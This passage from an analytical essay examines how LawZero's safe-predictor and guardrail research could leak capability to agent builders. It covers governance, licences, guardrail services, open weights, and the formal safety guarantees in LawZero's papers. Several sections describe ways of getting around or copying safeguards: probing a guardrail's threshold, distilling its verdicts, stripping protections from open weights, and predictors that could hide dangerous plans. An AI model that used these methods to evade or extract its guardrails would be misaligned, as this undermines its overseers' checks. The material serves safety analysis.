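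In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investment. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and many billions later.

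This structure was strong on paper, and in November 2023 the board used its power to dismiss Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

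Legal control of OpenAI gave the board little power once the staff could leave together for a company that had the money and computers to employ them. People still disagree about whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman, but either way the episode suggests that a nonprofit board would struggle to stop a profitable project against the wishes of its staff and its main supplier of computing.

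In December 2024, OpenAI proposed creating a public benefit corporation to run its business. Such a company is for-profit but must balance shareholders' returns with a public purpose. The nonprofit would own shares in it but no longer have control. After objections and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, although PYMNTS had reported in June that it was already complete.

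The new structure removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, so its formal control does not depend on its share of the profits. A Foundation committee can also stop a release on safety grounds. However, nearly the same people sat on both boards when the change took effect, so the Foundation's directors would mostly have been supervising themselves.

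OpenAI therefore went from a nonprofit with no investors to a nonprofit that controls one of the world's most valuable companies, which builds agents. Patriquin gives the company's valuation in March 2026 as US$852 billion. OpenAI's nonprofit status gave the two attorneys general grounds to intervene and probably kept the Foundation in control, but it did not keep OpenAI out of the AI race.

Unlike the early OpenAI, LawZero hopes that other organisations will pay for, and perhaps carry out, the full-scale training, so it may never have to become a company. But whoever pays will have bargaining power, and LawZero would need that partner most after spending its own money to show that the method works.

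METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has avoided this pressure so far. It tests what AI agents can do and whether they might be dangerous. It relies on donations and says it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free model access and computing credits. METR has not sold models or needed to train one at the largest scale, and its costs have stayed within what donors can afford.

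Even so, other people can use what METR publishes. In 2024 it released RE-Bench, a set of seven tasks that measure how well agents do AI research engineering, and developers could train agents on tasks like these. METR's example suggests that a nonprofit can avoid commercial activity as long as its work is cheap. LawZero's guardrail and small experiments might be cheap enough for that, but its full-scale agent will not be.

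### Governments and the leapfrog proposal

Bengio agreed with Wiblin that a struggling AI company might bet on a new method, but he would prefer a group of countries to do it. He said this coalition would develop AI safely and for everyone's benefit, and would be interested in safe AI that could "leapfrog" current methods. He thinks governments should pay for the most advanced systems because safety is a public good. Everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay, so companies have too little reason to provide it.

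The trouble is that leapfrogging means overtaking somebody. Bengio compares the present competition to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose there are two groups of countries, and each can develop AI carefully or rush. These invented scores show how well one group does:

| | The other group is careful | The other group rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
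| Careful | 3 | 1 |
| Rush | 4 | 2 |

Each group scores one point more by rushing, whatever the other group does. Both therefore rush and score 2, although both would have scored 3 by being careful.

Suppose LawZero's method makes AI both safer and more capable, which adds 2 points for any group that uses it. A careful group that uses the method scores 5 or 3, while a rushing group without it still scores 4 or 2. Being careful is now the better choice, which is the appeal of Bengio's idea. But if the rushing group copies only the parts that raise capability, it also gains 2 points and scores 6 or 4. Rushing is then better by one point, as before, and everyone has more powerful AI.

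Public funding could lead to this outcome without anyone intending it. A government might first pay for a guardrail and some small experiments. If they went well, ministers would have to show voters what the country had gained, and a national company selling capable agents would impress voters more than a safety test. Ministers might then offer to pay for the full-scale agent if domestic companies got it first. Other governments would respond by spending more on their own programmes. LawZero would still be a nonprofit with no shareholders, but its main funder would have its own reasons to hurry.

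Canada and Germany have described their cooperation partly in terms of commercial competitiveness and technological sovereignty. Ministers stressed the importance of "growing commercial champions capable of competing globally", according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025). In February 2026 the two countries signed a declaration on AI and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). When they announced the money for LawZero in September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said it would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity". In the same announcement, Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, talked about jobs and helping Canadian industries compete, and Bengio said the money would improve both nations'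 technological sovereignty.

BetaKit reported the funding alongside LawZero's earlier claim that its structure protects it from government pressure. The funding and the claim do not have to conflict, because "sovereignty" can mean that a country's hospitals and ministries do not depend on a few American companies, and a country can want that without trying to outcompete other countries. Nothing in the announcement shows that either government has asked LawZero for stronger agents. But both have told voters they expect an economic return, and LawZero will probably have to ask them for more money.

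Bengio proposed shared control to address the danger of a race. He argued that if ten governments were in charge, one bad government would be less able to take over the decisions. Companies could still do much of the work. The members would sign a treaty with verification, so that even countries that distrusted each other would prefer it to no treaty.

The scores above give a rough idea of how good verification would have to be. Suppose both groups promise to be careful and one secretly rushes. If the other finds out, it rushes too, and the cheat's score falls from 4 to 2. If the probability of discovery is *p*, the cheat's expected score is 4(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 4 − 2*p*. Keeping its promise would earn it 3, so cheating is worse only if *p* is more than one half. If everyone has the more capable method, all the scores rise by 2 and the threshold stays the same. In this simple case, inspectors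 would have to catch cheating more than half the time, and early enough for the other side to respond.

Wiblin doubted that a coalition would be much safer than a company. He argued that ten or twenty governments could jointly oppress everyone else, or one member could seize control from the others. The leaders might not represent their own people, and governments, unlike companies, already have armies. Bengio replied that the coalition should begin with democracies that agree on clear commitments, and later grow to include the whole world. He compared this to the hopes behind the United Nations, but admitted that those may never have worked out in practice and did not claim that his own plan was guaranteed to work.

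Starting with democracies makes agreement easier but leaves out some of the countries most likely to race. China, for example, would see a group of rivals trying to overtake it, whatever they promised in their treaty about the future. Inviting such countries early would slow the project and might mean sharing the method with governments LawZero does not trust. Bengio's proposal addresses the danger of one country controlling AI better than the danger of two groups competing over it.

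For now the coalition consists of two governments funding one nonprofit, LawZero, and they have announced no treaty about what it builds. The grant agreement is the most practical place to set limits. The nearest comparison is a plan by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund high-risk research. ARIA intended to give £18 million to a single organisation to do the machine learning for Safeguarded AI, its programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees. Applicants had to explain how they would govern and secure the organisation, as well as what research they would do.

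ARIA later dropped the plan, as general models from the leading companies became better at the work it had wanted the organisation for, so nobody knows whether the terms would have survived an attractive commercial offer. The cancellation also shows that a public funder can change its mind for sensible reasons and leave a research group without the money it had planned on.

Canada and Germany could still borrow the idea of settling governance before they pay. They could forbid LawZero to sell exclusive rights to its method and require a board vote before it shares training details with any company that builds agents. They could also promise in writing that further money will not depend on LawZero producing an agent by a certain date. The September announcement mentions no such conditions, although the agreements behind it may contain some. LawZero would get these terms more easily now, while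 a few hundred million dollars covers its plans, than later, when it needs billions that few organisations can provide.

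## Licences and controlled access to models

A condition in a grant agreement binds only LawZero. To control what other people do with its work, LawZero needs either a legal right it can enforce against them or a way to keep the model on its own computers. Legal rights work fairly well against people who copy a program or a model, but much less well against people who read a paper and build their own version.

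### What the law can restrict

Copyright protects code, but not the method it implements. If LawZero released the code for its data pipeline, it could forbid companies to copy it, but a company's engineers could still read the paper and write their own program without needing a licence.

In November 2023, a developer noticed that Yi, a language model from the Chinese company 01.AI, had the same architecture as Meta's Llama models, with two parts renamed. The company had trained its own weights. It agreed to restore the original names and kept distributing the model. Meta had already published a description of the architecture, so anyone could build on it.

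Lawyers disagree about whether anyone owns the copyright in model weights, because American copyright requires a human author and the weights are produced by a training program. A developer can require people to accept a contract before they download a model, but someone who gets the file from a third party has not agreed to it.

Trade secret law protects confidential information from theft and breaches of confidentiality, but only until somebody publishes it. Of these rights, only a patent would let LawZero stop a stranger from using a method it has already published.

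| Instrument | What it could restrict | Who would notice a breach | Who could sue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use-restricted licence | Listed uses of the code or weights | Usually only the user's own staff | LawZero, as licensor |
| Research-only licence | Commercial use | Competitors or customers, once a product appears | LawZero, as licensor |
| Share-alike licence | Distributing a changed version on closed terms | Anyone who receives the product | The copyright owner |
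| Patent | Using the method, in countries that granted the patent | Hardly anyone, if the use is in training | The patent owner |
| Contract with a named partner | Anything the partner agrees to | Auditors, if the contract admits them | LawZero, but only against the partner |

### Licences on code and weights

Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) let people use a model for anything except the purposes on a list. BigScience, the research collaboration that built the language model BLOOM, used one in 2022, as did the developers of Stable Diffusion. The lists forbid uses such as harassment and giving medical advice, and anyone who passes the model on must pass on the restrictions too. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff et al., 2024) puts the number of software and model repositories with such licences at about 40,000 by the end of 2023.

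LawZero could write its own list of prohibited uses, but it could not forbid all use with agents, because the guardrail's customers run agents. It would have to forbid something narrower, such as training an agent on the predictor's scores or letting the predictor choose actions with the harm check switched off. A company would do either of these on its own computers, so LawZero would probably learn of a breach only if an employee reported it or the company described it in a paper.

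A share-alike licence lets people change a program as long as they release the changed version on the same terms. Such a licence would do almost nothing to contain LawZero's data pipeline, although courts in Germany and the United States have enforced share-alike licences, and these licences have helped to keep software such as Linux open. The best-known one, the GNU General Public License, applies when somebody distributes the program. A company could run the pipeline on its own data, train a model on the result and sell access to the model without distributing the pipeline. The stricter Affero licence also covers people who use a changed program over a network, but a chatbot's customers don't use the program that prepared its training data.

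Share-alike terms are also unsuited to limiting spillover. Even if they worked, they would make a company publish its improvements, which other agent builders could then use.

A research-only licence is easier to enforce because a product on sale is visible, but it still allows a university or a company's research group to build a stronger agent and publish the method.

### LLaMA and later models

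On 24 February 2023, Meta announced a research-only release of LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights each. It sent the weights to researchers whose applications it approved, under a licence that barred commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights through a file-sharing network.

GitHub and Hugging Face took down copies of the models and tools for downloading them at Meta's request, but a file-sharing network has no central copy to delete. By mid-March, a programmer had got the smaller models running on a laptop. In July, Meta ended its research-only policy after less than five months by releasing Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

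The licence did have some effect on companies that had reason to fear a lawsuit. In April 2023, the company Together and several partners started RedPajama, a project to recreate LLaMA's training data so that businesses could use a similar model without Meta's restrictions. The restriction gave others a reason to make an unrestricted version, as had happened with GPT-2's training data.

The terms on later Llama models forbade military use. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at People's Liberation Army institutions, had built a military intelligence tool on a Llama model. Reuters learned of the tool from a paper the researchers had published. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it had no practical way to take the model back.

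In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt, Li and colleagues traced licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the cases where a model went into an application, the application's developers breached the model's licence by replacing its restrictive terms with permissive ones. Many of them probably did so by mistake. This figure does not measure how many people then put the models to a forbidden use, but a restriction can disappear the first time a model is reused. If 35.5% of developers dropped the restriction at each reuse, about 27% of copies would still carry it after three.

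Copied weights are sometimes easier to recognise than forbidden uses. In 2024, a team at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest suspected that students at Stanford had released a copy of its model. Both models could read characters from ancient bamboo slips, a skill the Chinese team had trained into its model using scans it had labelled itself and never published. Both also made the same mistakes. The students apologised and withdrew their model. LawZero could train a similar hidden skill into its predictor, which would help it prove copying if it could query the suspected copy. This test would not detect a company that had used LawZero's method but not its weights.

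### Patents held to block a use

A patent would bind even companies that had never signed an agreement or copied any code. LawZero could offer a free licence to anyone who used its whole method, including consequence invariance, and refuse one to anyone who wanted only the parts that raise capability.

One precedent comes from biology, where the Broad Institute licensed its patents on the gene-editing tool CRISPR to Monsanto in 2016 for use in crops. The licence forbade gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, and seeds engineered to produce sterile plants. But a company that sells an engineered crop usually has to tell a regulator how it made the crop, and anyone can buy the seeds and test them. A finished language model provides much less evidence of how it was trained.

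Timing is another problem, because European patent law gives inventors almost no time to apply after they publish, whereas American and Canadian law generally give them a year. LawZero described its labels in 2025 and its fuller method in the middle of 2026. Unless it applied before publishing, it can no longer get a European patent on what those works disclose. It could apply in the United States and Canada until about the middle of 2027 for anything that first appeared in the 2026 paper.

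A patent on the labels would probably be weak. Gao and colleagues had published their method of putting web addresses in front of training text, and LawZero would have to show that its labels were more than an obvious next step. In 2025, an American appeals court also rejected patents that only applied ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data. A patent on the training objective would have a better chance, because the objective changes how the network learns. But LawZero would have to publish a working description of the objective, normally 18 months after applying, so it could not both patent the objective and keep it secret.

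Google holds patents on the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and on dropout, a common training technique that switches off random parts of a network. Its competitors routinely use the transformer. Large companies mostly keep such patents to deter lawsuits from each other, and LawZero, which has no significant products, would be unusual if it wanted to enforce one. It would also need patents in every country where a competitor might train a model.

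### Contracts with named partners

A contract can bar a partner from using an idea, which copyright cannot do. If LawZero shared its training code with a developer of language models, the contract could limit use of the code to one project, let an auditor inspect training records, and set a payment for any breach. LawZero would also know who had the code, which it would not know after a public release.

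The partner would want something in return. It is unlikely to give up using an idea that its competitors can read about for free, so a contract is most useful for parts that LawZero has not published. The contract also binds only the company that signed it. Trade secret law forbids engineers from taking files with them when they leave for a competitor.

Theft of confidential files can go unnoticed. Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, sued Uber in 2017 after a former engineer had downloaded about 14,000 of them. A supplier had helped alert Waymo by accidentally copying it on an email with drawings of an Uber circuit board. Uber settled the case for shares worth about $245 million.

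The penalty needed to deter a company from breaking its agreement depends on how likely the company is to pay it. Suppose a company expects to gain $50 million from a breach, there is a 10% chance that LawZero finds out, and LawZero would then win in court half the time. The company has a 5% chance of paying, so the penalty must exceed $1 billion for the company to expect a loss. If an auditor raised the chance of discovery to 80%, a penalty just over $125 million would be enough. LawZero would therefore gain more from the right to inspect than from a longer list of forbidden uses.

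### Offering the guardrail as a service

Under structured access, LawZero would keep the weights and let customers send questions to a service. When a company's agent proposed an action, the company would send the service a description of it and receive a reply before the agent acted.

The system that Bengio and colleagues describe can return a probability and the latent statements behind it, but a guardrail needs to return only "allow" or "block". Customers would often want the fuller reply, because an engineer who has to fix a blocked action needs to know what was wrong with it. But the explanations would also be the most useful material for training a copy of the system.

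A customer could collect that material through normal use of the guardrail. A company that checked 200,000 actions a day would have 73 million examples after a year, each with a description of the action and the service's verdict. In March 2023, Stanford researchers made a passable chatbot called Alpaca by training the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model for less than $500. The company would collect that many examples in a little over six hours.

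Leaving out the probability helps only if the customer cannot change the threshold. Otherwise the customer could ask whether the risk is above 50%, then above 25% or 75%, and keep halving the range. Seven questions would locate the probability to within one percentage point.

OpenAI and other companies forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, and they watch for accounts that seem to be doing so. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average of about 670 exchanges per account is hard to distinguish from normal use. Anthropic detected the accounts and could close them, but it could not take back the answers already collected.

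If the guardrail service only judges whether an action would cause one of a few serious harms, a copy trained on its verdicts mostly learns to recognise those harms. Safety might even improve if more companies had such a copy.

The service would leak much more capability if customers could choose what counts as harm. Suppose the company with the crashed website defines harm as "the site is still down in an hour". The service would then give a harm score of 0.70 to restarting the server, 0.45 to going back to yesterday's version, and 0.20 to rebuilding the database. The company would be using the guardrail to predict which fix is most likely to work, and its agent could pick the option with the lowest score.

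This feature is likely to be in demand. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes models that classify content according to whatever policy the developer supplies, and presents this as an advantage because the results are tailored to the developer's use case. *AI Safety* (2026) goes further and sketches a deployment in which LawZero's predictor would estimate both the likely benefits and the likely harms of an important action before an agent takes it. A service that returned both estimates would provide most of what an agent needs to choose its actions.

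LawZero could let customers choose from a fixed list of harms and could itself review any additions. A bank could then ask about fraud or the loss of customer records, but not about whether a trade would make money. The guardrail would be less flexible than OpenAI's, so some customers would choose OpenAI's instead.

A service has other drawbacks for both sides. Customers would have to send LawZero descriptions of what their agents are doing, which a hospital or a bank may be unable to do. Customers' agents would stop, or run unchecked, whenever the service failed. LawZero would have to pay for enough computing to answer every question quickly.

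### Releasing a guardrail built on an open model

LawZero plans to fine-tune a guardrail from an open-weight model, and it could give customers the guardrail's weights instead of running a service. The closest comparison is OpenAI's safeguard models, which OpenAI fine-tuned from its own open-weight models. It released them in two sizes under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell them. Customers can run these models on their own computers, which avoids the problems of sending data to a service.

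LawZero's choice of starting model would affect what it could do with the result. A model's licence can determine whether people may publish changed versions or later sell their work (Gupta, 2025, *Demystifying Hugging Face Licenses*). An Apache-licensed model would let LawZero keep its fine-tuned weights private or put its own restrictions on them, while a Llama model would come with Meta's conditions.

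LawZero's record gives little indication of which terms it would choose. Its *Research* page lists papers but no downloadable models or model licences. LawZero has released the code for one set of experiments on other developers' models, but that code does not train a predictor, so its terms matter little here.

A fine-tuned guardrail would add less to what agent builders have than a predictor trained from scratch. The starting model is already public, so the new material is whatever LawZero's fine-tuning changed. But a developer can isolate that change by subtracting the original weights from LawZero's, and can then add the difference to another version of the same starting model:

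new weights = agent's weights + (guardrail's weights − original weights).

Subtracting a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version gives the changes made by fine-tuning. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco et al., 2022) showed that adding these changes to another model built from the same base sometimes transfers a skill without further training. If LawZero's fine-tuning made a model better at judging what is true, somebody could try to give an agent built from the same base that improvement in an afternoon.

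Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its protections. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which Bengio co-authored, reviews the evidence on this. It describes disabling a filter outside the model as trivial, and LawZero's threshold is such a filter. Protections trained into the weights are slightly more durable, but enough fine-tuning can undo them in any model, and developers have shared thousands of text models altered to remove them. Even fine-tuning with no bad intent can weaken these protections. Developers can at best make removal difficult.

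Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better in some cases. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out most of a scientific field can leave a model ignorant of it, and that later fine-tuning does not easily reverse this. One team did the filtering for less than 1% of the cost of training. Filtering worked less well for general tendencies, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, and one attempt had little effect. It is also unclear whether filtering can help when a dangerous skill is closely tied to a useful one.

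LawZero could leave recipes for weapons out of its training data, but it could not filter out the ability that would help agent builders. That ability is good prediction, which is the model's whole purpose, and a model without it would not be a useful guardrail.

### Whether to release the predictor's weights

The public argument about open weights is mostly about crime. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes a 2026 open letter in favour of them, signed by Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other companies. Supporters argue that criminals will get such models anyway and that other people need them for defence. They also worry that everybody will depend on a few companies that can change the rules or withdraw the service. Anthropic did not sign, and said it supported open models that lack dangerous capabilities. Opponents of open weights point out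 that anyone can retrain a downloaded model to hack, whatever its developer intended.

In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) said that open weights speed up AI development, including safety research, and that his own group relies on the leading open models. He also thought open weights had a good political effect because they distribute power. But he warned that once such models have dangerous capabilities, nobody can keep them from bad actors, who can delete the lines of code containing the safety conditions or fine-tune the model.

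Access to a model's weights and saved training versions lets researchers run experiments that are impossible through an ordinary question-and-answer service. In a LawZero study, *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of eight open-weight models. To find out when a model learns to notice such interference, they also tested versions of one model, Olmo, that its developers had saved at different stages of training and published. The version from before any fine-tuning already did better than chance, and each later version was right more than 95% of the time. Outside researchers would want to run this kind of test on LawZero's predictor.

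A company that downloads a predictor and trains it into an agent may be doing something legal that thousands of other companies do. It does not have to bypass any safeguards, and it breaches LawZero's licence only if the licence forbids this use. This differs from the misuse of most open models, where a criminal who downloads a chatbot, for example, has to break its safeguards and its licence to get help with a crime.

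The Astral Codex Ten essay is neutral on open weights and expects governments to act after the first serious incident, because politicians rarely prepare for a threat but react strongly once it has hurt somebody. That expectation is one of the essay's main reasons for patience, but it applies less well to capability spillover, which might never produce an incident that anyone could trace to the predictor. Agents would improve somewhat faster, and nobody would know how much of that was due to LawZero.

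The essay also argues that open weights are less frightening than they seemed in 2016, because people can use a model without having the computing power to improve on it. This is true of the first stage of training, which takes a lot of computing power. But reinforcement learning on a finished model usually takes much less, and it is the step that would turn a predictor into an agent.

Several proposals would replace the choice between open and closed with a series of levels. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, accepts that openness has usually been good for software but argues that developers should not release some very capable models openly, at least at first. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes that developers open models in proportion to the safety they have demonstrated, with government AI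 safety institutes setting the thresholds and tests. Casper and colleagues recommend partial access before a full release, so that a developer can still change its mind. They point out that OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025 after outsiders found that it encouraged self-harm, but could not have withdrawn its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

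These levels mostly depend on whether a model could help somebody make a weapon or break into a computer. A predictor could pass the tests for those dangers and still be very useful to people building agents. LawZero would need an additional test to measure that usefulness directly. It could give one team a fixed budget to turn the predictor into an agent, with reinforcement learning allowed, and give a second team the same budget and the best model already available. The difference in capability between the two agents would estimate how much releasing the predictor would help agent builders.

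Detecting a small difference between the agents would take a lot of testing. If both succeed at about 40% of tasks, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / n), where each agent attempts *n* tasks. With 100 tasks each, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the test could miss a fairly large gain. To detect a gain of 2 points with reasonable confidence, each agent would need to attempt about 4,800 tasks, or fewer if both attempted the same ones.

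A small guardrail fine-tuned from a public model might well pass such a test. LawZero could then publish its weights and let hospitals, banks and critics run it themselves. A predictor trained from scratch would pass only if it were little better than existing models, or if other developers had caught up with it. Until then, LawZero would do better to keep it behind a service that answers a fixed set of questions about harm, and to let outside researchers study the weights on LawZero's computers.

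## Putting safety guarantees ahead of predictive power

Access controls would matter less if the model contained little that an agent builder wanted. Under this safeguard, a research group focuses on proofs, calibration and estimates of harm, and improves general prediction only as far as that work requires. (If a predictor is calibrated, then, for example, about 80% of the statements it rates at 80% are true.) The group might pay for better accident records instead of a larger training run that would improve its model's answers about chemistry and history.

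LawZero has not adopted a policy of putting safety guarantees ahead of predictive power. Fornasiere and colleagues want to limit the system's goals and what it can do, but not its intelligence. Still, LawZero has published more on guarantees than on anything else, so its papers are useful for working out how much predictive power a guarantee needs.

### What the 2026 paper proves

In their 2026 safety paper, Bengio and colleagues argue separately for the predictor's accuracy and for its safety. They call results that follow from their definitions and requirements "theorems" or "propositions", and statements that rest on informal reasons "claims" or "assumptions".

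The main theorem is the C × R limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. R, again, is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band of similar error before training, and the researchers assume that training multiplies that share by at most C. The proof is short in outline. If P(b) is the probability that training ends in band *b*, then

P(dangerous) = Σ P(b) × P(dangerous | b) ≤ Σ P(b) × C × R = C × R.

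The algebra is hard to dispute. Whether the theorem is reassuring depends on the reasons for thinking that R and C are small.

R should be small because the theorem concerns harms that require many coordinated errors. Suppose a plot works only if the predictor wrongly rates 20 steps as safe. If a random predictor made each mistake one time in ten, independently, only one predictor in 10²⁰ would make them all. But a network that misjudges one step of a cyberattack will probably misjudge similar steps too, so the true share could be far larger. R also covers predictors with very little error, and randomly initialised networks almost never have so little, so nobody can estimate R for those low-error bands by generating random networks and counting the dangerous ones.

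C should be small because of consequence invariance, which means that training never uses the effects of a prediction. Such training does not directly favour dangerous predictors, though it could favour them by accident if whatever reduces error also tends to make a predictor dangerous.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate what the formal condition rules out with a marker that moves left or right along a line at random. Published forecasts of its next step can change the odds. A predictor that meets the condition must treat left and right as mirror images, so it cannot steer the marker to +5 from every starting point, because it would have to steer it equally strongly towards −5. It can still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image. The researchers acknowledge this gap and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the predictor's language can express, which they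 do not analyse.

The guarantee also depends on the data. If the dataset contains no evidence that a new chemical is toxic, an honest predictor may rate its release as safe without contradicting the theorem. The theorem does not cover questions written to trick the predictor, or several predictors that affect each other.

The accuracy argument has a larger gap. The researchers want the predictor to avoid confident mistakes, which they define using a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, the predictor fails if it assigns a probability above 95% to a statement that the exact Bayesian calculation puts below 90%, or a probability below 5% to one that the calculation puts above 10%. They prove that such failures become rare with enough training, but the proof assumes that the predictor's answers converge on the Bayesian ones, which is most of what a sceptic would want them to prove.

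They propose several ways to test their assumptions about language:

- Ask about the same claim in the factual form and in the "someone said" form, and check that the answers are consistent.
- Rephrase or translate a statement and see whether its probability changes.
- Give the predictor statements that contradict or imply each other.
- Ask factual questions in subjects where the training data contained almost nothing but things people had said.
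- Read samples of the hidden statements that the Explainer proposes.

Researchers could start on all of these with a small model. They are the kind of work this safeguard would favour, because most would reveal faults in the predictor without making it more capable.

### Why fine-tuning loses the guarantee

Bengio described the guarantee to 80,000 Hours as protection against anything a randomly initialised network could do only by extraordinary luck. It therefore requires training from scratch, because a pretrained language model may already have picked up human drives. If one in a hundred possible starting models were dangerous, instead of one in a billion, then with C at 1,000 the limit would be 10, which rules out nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1.

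Bengio would rather start his fine-tuning experiments from a base model, which has not yet had reinforcement learning. That removes one source of unwanted goals, but it does not make the theorem apply. Bengio and colleagues say their predictor does not start from a pretrained model, although experiments with one could provide evidence about whether the method improves honesty and reasoning.

LawZero's schedule therefore conflicts with the safeguard. Bengio wants a plan that provides something useful however little time is left, so the early systems will be "scrappy" and probably won't meet the conditions for the mathematical guarantee. The guarantee comes later, if someone pays for full training. Strictly applied, the safeguard would require the guarantee first, and companies would have to wait years for a guardrail that might reduce accidents now.

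Fine-tuning an existing model is the cheaper version, and therefore the most likely to spread. A company could fine-tune its own model on labelled data, get better reasoning if Bengio is right, and advertise a method "with mathematical guarantees" that do not cover its product. LawZero's first guardrail will not have the guarantee either. LawZero should state plainly, with every fine-tuned model it releases, that the guarantee does not apply. It should also spend part of its safety budget on evidence that does apply to these models, such as tests against agents trained to get past the guardrail.

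### An upper limit on harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a guardrail can put an upper limit on the risk of an action when the true theory of the world is unknown.

Suppose four theories are still possible after the guardrail has seen the data. The numbers are invented.

| Theory | Probability that it is true | Probability of harm if it is true |
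| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The weighted average probability of harm is 8.6%, so a guardrail that blocks anything above 10% would allow the action. But if theory 3 is true, the risk is 30%. A more cautious guardrail would use the highest estimate from any theory that is still plausible.

The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and counts a theory as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. With α at 0.08, the guardrail keeps the first three theories, estimates the harm at 0.30 and blocks the action. Lowering α to 0.04 adds theory 4 and raises the estimate to 0.90.

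Bengio and colleagues prove that this estimate is at least as high as the true risk at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as

α < δ × P(true theory),

where P(true theory) is the probability that the guardrail gave the true theory before it saw any data. They prove a simpler result for data that consist of independent draws from one fixed process. With enough data, the guardrail can use the theory with the largest product of the two columns, which is theory 4 in the table. The proof does not specify how much data is enough.

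The condition on α can make the guardrail too cautious. If the true theory had a prior probability of one in a thousand and the guardrail's owner wanted 95% confidence, α would have to be below 0.00005. A theory of how the world works would have a far lower prior. If the prior halves a theory's probability for each extra bit needed to write it down, a 100-bit theory has a prior of about one in 10³⁰. The guardrail would then have to account for a huge number of far-fetched theories, including some in which sending an email causes a disaster. The researchers list excessive caution among the unsolved problems.

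### The exploding slot machine

The 2024 paper tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had ten features that were either on or off. A hidden list of ten ones and zeros, one of 1,024 possible lists, determined which features counted toward the payout. An arm's average payout was the number of those features that were on, and each payout also included random noise. The agent knew the arms' features but had to work out the hidden list from its winnings, and it tended to choose arms it expected to pay well.

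If a payout went above a set limit, the machine exploded and the game ended. The researchers set the limit at roughly the average payout they expected from the best arm, so the most attractive arms were also the most dangerous. Each game lasted up to 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting. They compared four guardrails:

- One knew the hidden list and used the true probability of an explosion.
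- One used the weighted average over all 1,024 lists.
- One used the highest estimate from any plausible list, with different values of α.
- One used the simpler rule for independent data, although the data here were not independent.

The guardrail with access to the hidden list almost eliminated explosions when it blocked all but very small risks. When it allowed risks of up to 10% per turn, explosions were common. This is expected, because 25 turns at 10% each give a 93% chance of an explosion. Even 1% per turn gives 22%. Perfect information therefore does not help a guardrail much unless its threshold is set according to how often the agent will act.

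The averaging guardrail also prevented explosions at strict thresholds. At looser ones it often failed, and the agent generally won less than it did with the guardrail that had the list.

The cautious guardrail's performance depended heavily on α. It blocked almost everything when α was near 0, so there were few explosions and little reward, but it rarely blocked anything when α was near 1, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as simple averaging and sometimes worse, with more explosions and less reward. The rule for independent data was about as restrictive as the cautious guardrail with a low α.

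These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes a proof will make a guardrail better in practice. Each list started with a probability of 1/1,024, so the theorem provides no assurance unless α is below about 0.001. At higher values, the estimates were still high enough more often than the theorem required, but mostly because the guardrail overestimated small risks. With a large α, it usually underestimated the danger of arms that had a 50% chance of exploding. These results also come from a world in which a computer could check every possible theory, which nobody can do for theories written in ordinary language.

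### Whether safety and accuracy can be separated

Bengio and colleagues argue that, in their design, safety and accuracy support each other. A predictor with a hidden plan would have to give wrong answers to many related questions, and training penalises wrong answers. If they are right, a company does not have to give up capability to get safety, which is LawZero's best argument for adoption. But this link also makes putting safety guarantees first a weaker safeguard against capability spillover, because the work that makes deception harder also makes the predictor more useful to agent builders.

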